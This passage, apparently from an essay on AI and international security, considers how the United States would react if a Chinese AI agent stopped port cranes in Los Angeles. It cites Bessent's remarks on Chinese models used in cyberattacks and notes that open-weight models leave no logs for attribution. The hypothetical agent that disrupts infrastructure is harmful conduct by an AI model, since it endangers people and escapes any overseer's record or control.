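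If the roles were reversed, the United States would probably treat the notice with more suspicion. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 20 November Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese AI models that are being used in cyberattacks. If a Chinese agent stopped the cranes in Los Angeles, his staff would have to weigh Beijing's claim of an accident against that view. Beijing might also be unable to say whether it was an accident. If a Chinese company had published the model's weights, anybody in the world could be running the agent, and neither the company nor its government would have a log to send.
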